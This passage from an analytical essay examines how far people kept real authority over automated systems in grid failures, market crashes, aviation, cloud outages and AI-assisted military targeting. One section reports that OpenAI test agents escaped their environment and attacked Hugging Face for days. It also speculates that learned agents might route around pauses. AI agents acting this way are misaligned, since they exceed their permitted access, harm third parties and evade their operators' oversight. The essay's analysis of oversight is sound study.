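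Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk, a possible feedback loop between supervisors and the systems they review. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on users' approval. If a tired supervisor approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and the developer counts each approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans over accurate ones. Mitchell and colleagues have not observed this in a deployed product. It would be hard to detect from approval records, because the approval rate would rise just as it would if the system had improved.

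## Power grids, markets, aircraft and networks that act before people can

Engineers gave machines final control over some decisions long before anyone logged approvals, because no person could have made those decisions in time. Investigators have reconstructed failures of power grids, stock exchanges, airliners and large computer networks, sometimes to the second. Their accounts show how long people took to understand what a machine was doing, what they could still change by then, and who had chosen the rule it followed.

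### How a grid protects itself

A protective relay measures the current or voltage at one point on the grid and compares it with a setting that an engineer chose in advance. If the measurement crosses the setting, the relay opens a circuit breaker and disconnects the line, transformer or power station, typically within about a tenth of a second. Many relays also have a time delay, so that a brief disturbance can pass without disconnecting anything.

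Automatic load shedding saves the grid by cutting off some customers. European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz, or 50 cycles of alternating current per second. When a large power station fails and demand exceeds supply, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, more power stations disconnect to avoid damage and the grid collapses. In continental Europe, relays therefore start disconnecting blocks of customers at 49 hertz and disconnect more in steps down to 48 hertz.

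Grid companies decide in advance which districts belong to each block. This is the best case for pre-set rules, but it depends on the emergency being the kind the rule was written for, and the one on 28 April 2025 was not.

### The Iberian blackout

About 55 million people in Spain, Portugal and a small part of France lost power that day. The first disturbances were slow enough for people to handle. Voltage, frequency and power flows on the Iberian grid started to oscillate at 12:03 and again at 12:19. According to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026), operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some reactors (coils that lower voltage). These measures followed a protocol that the French and Spanish operators shared, and they stopped the oscillations.

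The operators' actions also raised the voltage. A lightly loaded line pushes voltage up, so the voltage rises when the same power spreads over more lines or when a country exports less. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by the association of Europe's transmission operators, shows that the voltage was still within its operating range after these actions. Ten minutes later, the operators had almost no time left to respond.

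| Time | What happened | What operators could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:03–12:22 | Two periods of oscillation | Choose and carry out several countermeasures |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points | Connect more reactors, if they could decide and act within a minute |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts | Almost nothing |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants producing another 1,655 megawatts disconnect | Nothing in time |
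| 12:33:19–12:33:24 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe and loses its links to France | Prepare to restore supply |

Each disconnection made the next more likely because Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. Reactive power is a back-and-forth flow of energy that grid operators use to control voltage. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, the voltage rose further, and relays disconnected other plants. Each relay protected the equipment behind it, but together the disconnections brought down the grid.

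At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. Operators had the rest in reserve but had to switch it on by hand, and they had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first large disconnection. They may not have seen the problem. The 2025 paper *The Iberian Blackout* locates the excess voltage at substations that the transmission operator could not observe.

Load shedding worked as designed but did not help. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) explains that engineers had designed the emergency plans mainly for falling frequency, whereas this failure came from rising voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which, by the mechanism Bialek describes, probably raised the voltage slightly more. The official scale for classifying grid incidents was also designed for slower failures. It counts a voltage violation only after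 30 seconds, but the voltage stayed more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to an excerpt from the final report in the blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

Many people had set the rules that governed those seconds. Spanish regulations kept wind and solar plants at a fixed proportion of reactive power and allowed the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while the limit in most of Europe is 420. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, which left little or no margin. Some owners had set their relays to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. At several conventional power stations, the voltage-control settings seemed to be the manufacturer's defaults. The engineers who chose those defaults probably didn't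 think they were making decisions about the Spanish grid, but their choices helped determine how it behaved.

The public inquiry's panel recommended that automatic control of the reactors replace manual switching, which had been too slow. If engineers choose the thresholds for automatic switching well, they will have more influence over the voltage in the next emergency than the operators had in this one. But the recommendations are voluntary, and an earlier inquiry into a 2024 failure in south-east Europe had already found similar causes.

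### Taking a grid back by hand

Portugal's transmission grid was fully back in service at 12:22 a.m. the next day, and Spain's at about 4:00 a.m. Restoration still depended heavily on people. Several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. Telephone systems also broke down at distribution companies and generators. The panel asked for realistic restart tests every three years.

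There is better evidence from Ukraine on the power to withdraw. On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of equipment at three regional electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the devices the companies used to operate substations remotely. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours. An American government team that interviewed the staff reported that the companies were still working with restricted control systems two months after the attack.

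The companies could do without their automation because their crews knew the network and could still work the breakers by hand. But this work did not require speed. An open breaker stays open until somebody closes it, so a ten-minute delay in reaching it makes the outage ten minutes longer. The episode does not show that people could have balanced a national grid by hand, or stopped a voltage rise within 57 seconds. The energy minister in the invented grid would need to know which of the software's tasks resemble closing a breaker and which resemble balancing supply with demand, because her staff could take over only the first kind.

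### The flash crash

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, when traders in American markets were already nervous, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts worth more than $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), the trader could have sold them as a block or handled the sale personally, but chose an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

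That rule contained a feedback loop. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If fast-trading firms passed contracts back and forth among themselves until the volume reached 50,000, the program would sell 4,500, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared. A person had chosen the rule in advance, but it ignored price, which a person selling by hand would have watched most closely.

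The price fell sharply, and trading firms spread the disruption to other markets. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes widespread disorder "within minutes". At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. Individual shares kept falling for longer, and a few sold for a penny. Most had recovered by about 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

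The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued their full report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. Its explanation was incomplete. In 2015, American authorities charged a trader in London with manipulating the same futures market on the day of the crash and said he had contributed to it.

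### How a trading pause buys time

The safeguard helped, but five seconds gave people no realistic chance to decide anything. Drivers in the simulator experiment described earlier needed at least eight seconds to anticipate hazards after taking back control, and a falling market is probably harder to read than a road. Some people may have changed their orders in those five seconds, but most of the new buying more likely came from programs.

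After the crash, regulators and exchanges introduced longer pauses for individual shares, and later combined them with price limits. The American arrangement works in this order:

1. Computers continually calculate a permitted range around the share's average price over the past five minutes. For most large companies it extends 5% either way during most of the trading day.
2. Exchanges reject any trade outside the range.
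3. If the best buying or selling price stays stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange stops trading in it for five minutes.
4. During those five minutes traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but nothing executes.
5. The exchange reopens with an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price.

The pause gives people time to act before orders execute. In normal trading, an order can execute within a fraction of a millisecond of arriving, so nobody can review it first. Once the pause starts, no waiting order can execute until the auction. A trader who needs 90 seconds to find out why her program is selling could not stop the next trade in normal trading, but in a five-minute pause she would have three and a half minutes left after her check. She could use that time to withdraw the program, ask the exchange whether its data are faulty, or call a client who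 might want to buy at the lower price.

The price triggers the trading pause, so the pause can start before anyone understands the problem. This is an advantage over an ordinary stop button, which someone must decide to press. However, the pause can't reverse earlier trades, and the time it provides is useful only if people can do more than wait.

Trading pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, which made it hard to value funds when trading in the shares they held kept stopping. Traders may also rush to sell before a pause begins. In January 2016, China suspended its rule for market-wide pauses after four trading days, two of which the rule had ended early.

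A stock exchange can halt trading for five minutes and investors will still own their shares. A power grid has no equivalent pause, because supply and demand have to match at every moment.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Price-based pauses protect the market from violent movements, but they may not trigger often enough to stop a single firm from ruining itself. Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had left an unused function in the software that sent its orders to exchanges. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly, and when the market opened on 1 August, certain orders activated the old function, which could not detect when an order was complete.

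The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* against Knight found that the software had been handling 212 small customer orders. In 45 minutes it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. The SEC's announcement of the case put the eventual loss at more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each of those 45 minutes.

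Unlike the operators in Spain, Knight's staff had time to act. According to Investment Executive, the faulty code had generated automated emails before the market opened, but the firm failed to act on these warnings. Once trading started, staff could have disconnected the software without first finding the fault. Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, recounts that Knight instead kept sending orders while its technology staff looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they made matters worse by removing the new code from the servers where it had been working properly.

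Knight had also set limits on how much capital it would risk. But its monitoring tool was not connected to the system that sent orders, so exceeding the limits did not stop the orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking a rule that requires firms with direct market access to have adequate risk controls.

A firm can avoid Knight's mistake by telling staff before any emergency that they may stop the system first and diagnose the fault later. If they have to explain the fault first, the firm keeps losing money until they do. Staff who can act on suspicion will sometimes stop the system unnecessarily, which loses a trading firm some business but could do far more harm in a hospital.

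### When pilots must obey the machine

A collision over southern Germany led aviation authorities to settle openly whether a machine or a human should prevail. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The German accident investigators gave the last minute in *BFU's Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Its main steps, in universal time, were these:

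- 21:34:42: TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic.
- 21:34:49: the air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend.
- 21:34:56: TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
- 21:35:03: the controller repeats his instruction.
- 21:35:24: TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster.
- 21:35:32: the aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board.

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both descended. The Tupolev's crew had noticed that their instructions conflicted. In the cockpit transcript reproduced in BFU's *View of the events (last minute)*, one of them says, "It says 'climb'", and another says the controller "is guiding us down". The collision came 36 seconds after the first TCAS command, so they could choose an instruction but had hardly enough time to work out which was right.

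The controller had less information than TCAS. He was working alone at two consoles and could not see the instructions TCAS was giving either crew. Maintenance had disabled his main telephone line and a visual collision warning. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the investigators found that international guidance on responding to such systems was ambiguous and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted it differently. A similar conflict between a controller and TCAS had almost caused a collision over Japan 17 months earlier.

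The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets common rules for flying, then stated explicitly that pilots must follow a TCAS command to climb or descend even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. The controller must not interfere while they do so, and takes over again once the conflict is past.

The main reason for this rule is coordination. TCAS gives the two crews opposite commands, which work only if each crew can count on the other to obey. A pilot who chose between TCAS and the controller case by case would make her aircraft unpredictable to the other crew, so discretion is dangerous here even when the pilot is skilled. The controller's instruction also takes time to speak and hear, while TCAS can revise its command from one second to the next.

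Giving TCAS commands precedence makes pilots less likely to correct a mistaken one. But the rule is narrow. It covers only climbing or descending in the last half-minute or so before a possible collision, it has a stated exception, and the pilot still flies the aircraft. People also kept the ability to change the system. After Überlingen, engineers revised TCAS so that it would more readily reverse its commands when one aircraft was doing the opposite of what it had been told. A public body took a defined part of the controllers' authority and gave its reasons, whereas the British Crown's authority drifted away.

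### A network that erased its own address

People had more time to act during the Amazon Web Services (AWS) failure of 19 and 20 October 2025, but still needed most of a day to resolve it. AWS rents computing power to other organisations. One of its databases, DynamoDB, relies on DNS, the internet system that turns a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how a program called the planner drew up new lists of these addresses, and three separate programs called enactors put them into effect.

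One enactor, running unusually slowly, checked that its list was newer than the one in use. The check was correct at the time, but before the enactor finished, another installed a much newer list. The slow enactor then overwrote the newer list with its old one. The second enactor was by then deleting outdated lists, and it deleted this one too. That left DynamoDB's main address in the region with no machines behind it, and the automation could not repair the entry. The check was out of date by the time the slow enactor acted on it, like the invented committee's list of customers, which was accurate when the dialysis clinic was still a warehouse.

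This happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes later, and had restored the entries by 2:25 a.m. By then other systems had accumulated so much unfinished work that they could not catch up, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering one of them. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off an automatic safeguard that kept taking healthy equipment out of service. The event ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began.

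AWS's customers could do little. Those with copies of their data in other regions could use the copies, but customers could not open a support request until 2:40 a.m. Some of the tools AWS's engineers relied on had also failed and needed repair before the main recovery could go ahead. A government that ran its benefits system in the region would have kept all its legal powers over the system but been unable to make it work.

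AWS itself could still turn off the automation. In its account, it describes automating these entries as "crucial", yet after the failure it disabled both programs worldwide until it could correct them. It could do this because it had written the programs, employed people who understood them, and could manage without them for a while. An organisation that buys such a system from a supplier may have none of these advantages.

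### Nine days to recognise one's own agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had been responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

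OpenAI didn't know either. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI responded to the announcement by asking Hugging Face whether OpenAI had been affected. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were looking at the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its responsibility the next day.

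Speed explains little of this delay. The attack went on for days, and a person watching the right information could have reacted. OpenAI had the formal authority to stop its agents throughout, but nobody there connected the agents' activity with what had happened to Hugging Face. Hugging Face ended the attack but had no authority over the agents. It could protect its own systems without knowing who was attacking them, but it could not stop the agents from acting elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a report that the agents seem to have been active on the open internet for several days.

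### Where people kept their authority

| Case | Who had set the rule | When people knew the cause | What they could still change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iberian blackout | Regulators, plant owners and manufacturers | Months later | How to restore supply |
| Flash crash | The trader who chose the program | Months later | Which extreme trades to cancel |
| Knight Capital | The firm's own staff | After heavy losses | Everything not yet traded |
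| Überlingen | Aviation authorities, ambiguously | After the collision | The aircraft's course, for 36 seconds |
| AWS | The company's engineers | After 50 minutes | The repair, and whether to keep the automation |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, which set the limits of the test | After nine days | Future access and later tests |

An approval gate on each action would not have been a practical remedy in any of these cases. People with real influence usually had it through a rule they had made earlier, the power to stop the system, or an inquiry that changed the rule afterwards. The final-gate view is more plausible when one person's approval covers a whole class of actions, as with Knight's decision to put new code into service. A second person who checked that installation properly could have prevented the loss, and would have had days to do it.

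Rules made in advance preserved human authority only when someone was responsible for how the rules worked together. Spain had rules for generators, relays and reactors, but nobody had made sure they would work together during a fast rise in voltage. TCAS did better after 2002 because one body could tell every airline what to do when two instructions conflicted.

Inquiries differ most in who can demand them. European law required an investigation of the Iberian blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists a panel of 49 members from grid operators and regulators, led by two people from grids the blackout had not affected. The panel could not assign blame and had to negotiate for some of its data, but the companies it was investigating did not decide what it could examine.

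AWS publishes accounts of its major failures because it has promised its customers that it will. It published its summary of the outage within three days, though The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* points out that the summary did not explain why the repair took so long. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That excluded the following week, when OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible, and which a regulator interested in human control would have wanted to examine first.

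### What fixed rules cannot show about learned systems

Most of the machines in these cases followed rules that someone had written. A relay disconnects at its setting every time, and if the setting is wrong, an engineer can find and change it. AWS could trace its failure to one check that ran too early. Even so, people failed to foresee what thousands of such rules would do together, so being able to read each rule is not enough to predict how the whole system will behave.

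OpenAI's agents are the exception. An agent's behaviour comes largely from training on examples, and the agent has no equivalent of a relay's setting. Investigators can study what it did and run it again, but they may not find a rule to correct. More training might remove the unwanted behaviour only in the cases they test, or change something that had been working. METR and Redwood's 91-page report deals largely with how the agents collaborated, a question that does not arise with relays.

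TCAS could also be given precedence because its task is narrow. Its inputs are mainly the heights, distances and speeds of a few aircraft, and its commands are essentially to climb, descend or hold steady, so engineers can simulate enormous numbers of encounters before anyone relies on it. Engineers have since used computer optimisation instead of hand-written logic to produce the decision tables for its successor, ACAS X, but they could still test the finished tables, which do not change in flight. An agent that reads documents and writes its own programs, however, can encounter situations that no test included.

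Learned agents may also be harder to stop. When a pause halts trading in a share, a fixed selling program waits or fails, but a learned agent might look for another way to reach its goal, including one its operators are not watching. The pauses and cut-offs that work on markets are therefore some reason to build similar ones for agents, but little evidence that they would contain them.

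## Human approval in the use of force

Relays and trading systems act without human approval because it would come too late. Armed forces say they still require it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, said that humans "will always make final decisions" about what to shoot and when, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). He also said that AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. He promised that humans would keep formal authority, but whether they also have practical authority depends largely on what information they see and how long they have to question it.

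### From detection to strike order

The main AI tool in the campaign was the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by a Washington research institute, describes it from public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished company documents. A target that first appears in live imagery passes through roughly these steps:

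1. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used 179 sources of data in 2024.
2. Computer-vision software labels objects that may be targets, and a yellow box appears around each one.
3. An analyst checks the label.
4. A user selects a target. The software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by time, distance and fuel.
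5. The user chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

In a planned campaign, many targets start as entries in an intelligence database. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can use Maven to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally review a target before a crew launches a weapon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Maven now comes between the first intelligence and those reviews.

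The person approving a strike therefore sees a marked object on a map and a ranked list of ways to attack it, which helps her decide how to strike. She also needs to know how old the imagery is, who last confirmed what the building is used for, and who is inside before she can decide whether to strike at all. CSIS's account of the demonstrations doesn't indicate whether the screen shows any of this.

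Software may also prepare the material that reviewers use to check a strike. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists estimating civilian harm among the tasks that AI tools perform or assist. Air Force Times reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model inside Maven, drafts a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who only has to approve a finished draft may lose practical authority in the way *The Chancellor Trap* describes.

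CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. Its most striking evidence comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS gives no error rate for either cell. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Palantir has since improved the software, and the figures provide little evidence about fixed sites that people had identified years earlier.

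### What 86 seconds can and cannot show

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. A single approver working without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each target.

This is only a rough measure, because approvers work in parallel. Ten of them would have had more than 14 minutes per target. Staff had also prepared many targets beforehand, and commanders could have approved some of them days before the first missile launch. The opening day was also unusually intense. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, which would give the same hypothetical approver just over four minutes per target.

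The calculation does show that no single commander examined every target from scratch on the day. To learn more, an investigator would need to know how many people approved targets, when, and which proposals they refused. RUSI concludes that the degree of human oversight in the campaign remains unclear.

How much Maven raised the pace is also uncertain. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before the system, while RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026) cites experts who say the opening assault was about twice the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq.

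People set the deadline for finalising targets. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time for this work. Commanders also had a military reason to hurry, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond. But a strike on a building can usually wait a day, whereas a failing power grid has to shed load within a fraction of a second. Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and commanders could have spent some of the saved time on checking.

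### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Some other counts are closer to 170.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that it was walled off from the base, with separate entrances, by 2017 and had painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. It also had its own website. Yet the American target record still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The invented grid had the same fault, since its software classified a dialysis clinic as a warehouse.

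Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, and the investigation's report was still unpublished in October. Some of the main claims are better supported than others.

| Claim | Support | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American missiles hit a working school | Satellite images, weapons analysis, UN investigators and Pentagon officials | Well established, though by September the US had not publicly accepted responsibility |
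| The target record was out of date | Officials in the investigation and earlier accounts of preliminary findings | Consistent across reports |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Officials in the investigation | Reported by unnamed sources; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| AI chose the school as a target | No published finding | Unproven |

The claim that AI chose the school goes beyond the evidence. According to the officials, the site was already misclassified when someone entered it into Maven, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. It is unclear from this account whether the recommendation came from the software's ranking or a person's judgement. Klare describes a preliminary assessment that the school was on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. But software that lists Revolutionary Guard sites will include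 any school that people have recorded as one. Klare also cites officials who told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology.

Human error and overreliance on AI are compatible explanations. The officials said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. The staff may therefore have relied on the software for a check that Palantir had never promised. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition was meant to expose such gaps.

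A longer review at the final approval step would have helped only if the approver had looked beyond the target record. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Connecting the two could have helped, provided that the software alerted someone to the analyst's remarks.

The Pentagon also had teams of specialists who looked for civilians near proposed targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of these teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. The officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the site, but it would have given the approver a source other than the record itself, as the original files did for the child-welfare workers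 in Allegheny County.

Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Its value will depend on whether it compares the record with newer evidence, because a program that checked old entries only against each other would have found nothing wrong in Minab.

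In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in another strike that day. It also found that American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires.

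By October, the Pentagon's investigation of the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for months. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials planned that month to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, while lawmakers in both houses of Congress had drafted bills to force its release. A retired general quoted by Air Force Times said that a commander will ultimately answer for any strike. Outsiders cannot determine which commander should answer for this one, or for which decision, until they know who approved the target and what that person saw.

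### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that Israel's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the sources, the main check for junior suspects was whether the target was a man, although an internal sample had found the system wrong about 10% of the time.

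The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that the military used no AI system to identify militants, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Chatham House quotes it as saying that information systems are "merely tools for analysts". The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is. They may conflict less over the quality of review, because officers could spend only 20 seconds on a target even if the rules required an independent examination. No outside body has published an audit that would settle the matter.

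The 20 seconds and Iran's 86 seconds measure different things. The first is an officer's estimate of how long he spent on each target, and the second is the length of a day divided by the number of strikes. The officer also said he handled dozens of targets a day. Fifty targets at 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes, so the number of approvals cannot by itself explain why each was so short. Other possible reasons are his other duties, pressure from superiors for more targets, and his belief that checking was pointless.

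If the reported error rate was right, about five of those 50 people would have been wrongly marked. Checking that a target was male could not have identified civilian men who had a militant's name or telephone.

### Patriot crews and Stanislav Petrov

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles, shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as a radar-seeking missile. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so its operators lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system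 would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot, again after the system had reported a missile. In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised operating practices and training that were largely automatic and had taught crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units. With so many friendly aircraft, even a very low error rate could produce a fatal mistake.

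Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow when satellites signalled the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. He did not believe the warning and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Soviet investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

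Petrov's job was to pass on or reject warnings, and he could not launch anything himself. Soviet leaders would also have had reports from ground radar, so nobody knows whether passing the warning on would have started a war. His judgement still kept a false warning from people who would have had only minutes to respond.

| Person at the gate | Time to decide | Information besides the machine's | Risk of saying no |
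| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot crew facing the Tornado | About a minute | Very little | Death, if the missile was real |
| Officer using Lavender, by his account | About 20 seconds chosen by the officer | Other intelligence, hardly used | Losing a target and displeasing superiors |
| Approvers of the Minab target | Not public | Newer images and an analyst's remarks, outside the target record | Delaying part of the opening assault |
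| Petrov | A few minutes | Knowledge of the system and of what a real attack should look like | Losing minutes of warning, if the attack was real |

Petrov had more time than the Patriot crew, but he also had reasons to doubt the alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the warning system was new and had been rushed into service, so he distrusted it, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The Patriot crew were in a war in which Iraq was firing missiles, so the alarm matched what they expected. An officer approving an airstrike likewise expects the sites on a target list to belong to the enemy.

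He also had only one alarm to judge. If the satellites had reported five missiles every hour for a month, he might have dismissed the next alarm out of habit, even if the attack was real. He was cautious partly because he did not want to be responsible for a war. The Patriot crew faced the opposite pressure, since hesitating could have killed them.

Even so, Petrov's case is weak evidence that a human approver will usually be right. He later said that he had been only about half sure. The case is famous because he guessed correctly, and it cannot show how he would have responded to a real attack. Judging his skill would require knowing how often he was right about both false alarms and real attacks, as in the experiments on automation bias. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm, which did little to encourage similar judgement in others.

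### Minutes to decide on nuclear war

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A submarine-launched missile fired from near the coast can arrive in 15 minutes or less. Detecting and assessing the launch, reaching the president, and sending an order to the launch crews take up part of that time. By common estimates, the president has about ten minutes or less to decide. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes.

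In the United States, only the president has the authority to order a nuclear launch. Officers check that the order is valid and comes from the president, but nobody else has to agree with it. Nobody can recall the missiles once they are in flight. The president's practical authority is therefore enormous but fragile, because the decision may rest solely on a short briefing based on warning systems.

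The deadline exists partly because of a US policy of keeping the option to launch its land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. Submarines at sea would survive such an attack, so a president willing to rely on them could wait until the warning proved true or false. Defenders of the policy answer that waiting could mean losing hundreds of missiles, and that an attack on Washington might kill the president or cut communications before any order went out.

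On 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it created no inspections or legal duties and did not define control. It also covered only the decision itself, whereas the United States, Britain and France had committed in 2022 to keep people involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out such a decision. Petrov's job was to inform the decision, so a government could replace an officer like him with software and still comply with the 2024 statement, as long as a leader gave the final order.

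### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and it leaves "appropriate" undefined. American officials have defended this flexibility by arguing that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting. A ship defending itself against a dozen missiles needs a different arrangement from a drone searching a town.

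The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, and the directive exempts some human-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. These systems are exempt because they may have only seconds to respond, but the exemption also covers conditions like those in which the Patriot crews made their mistakes.

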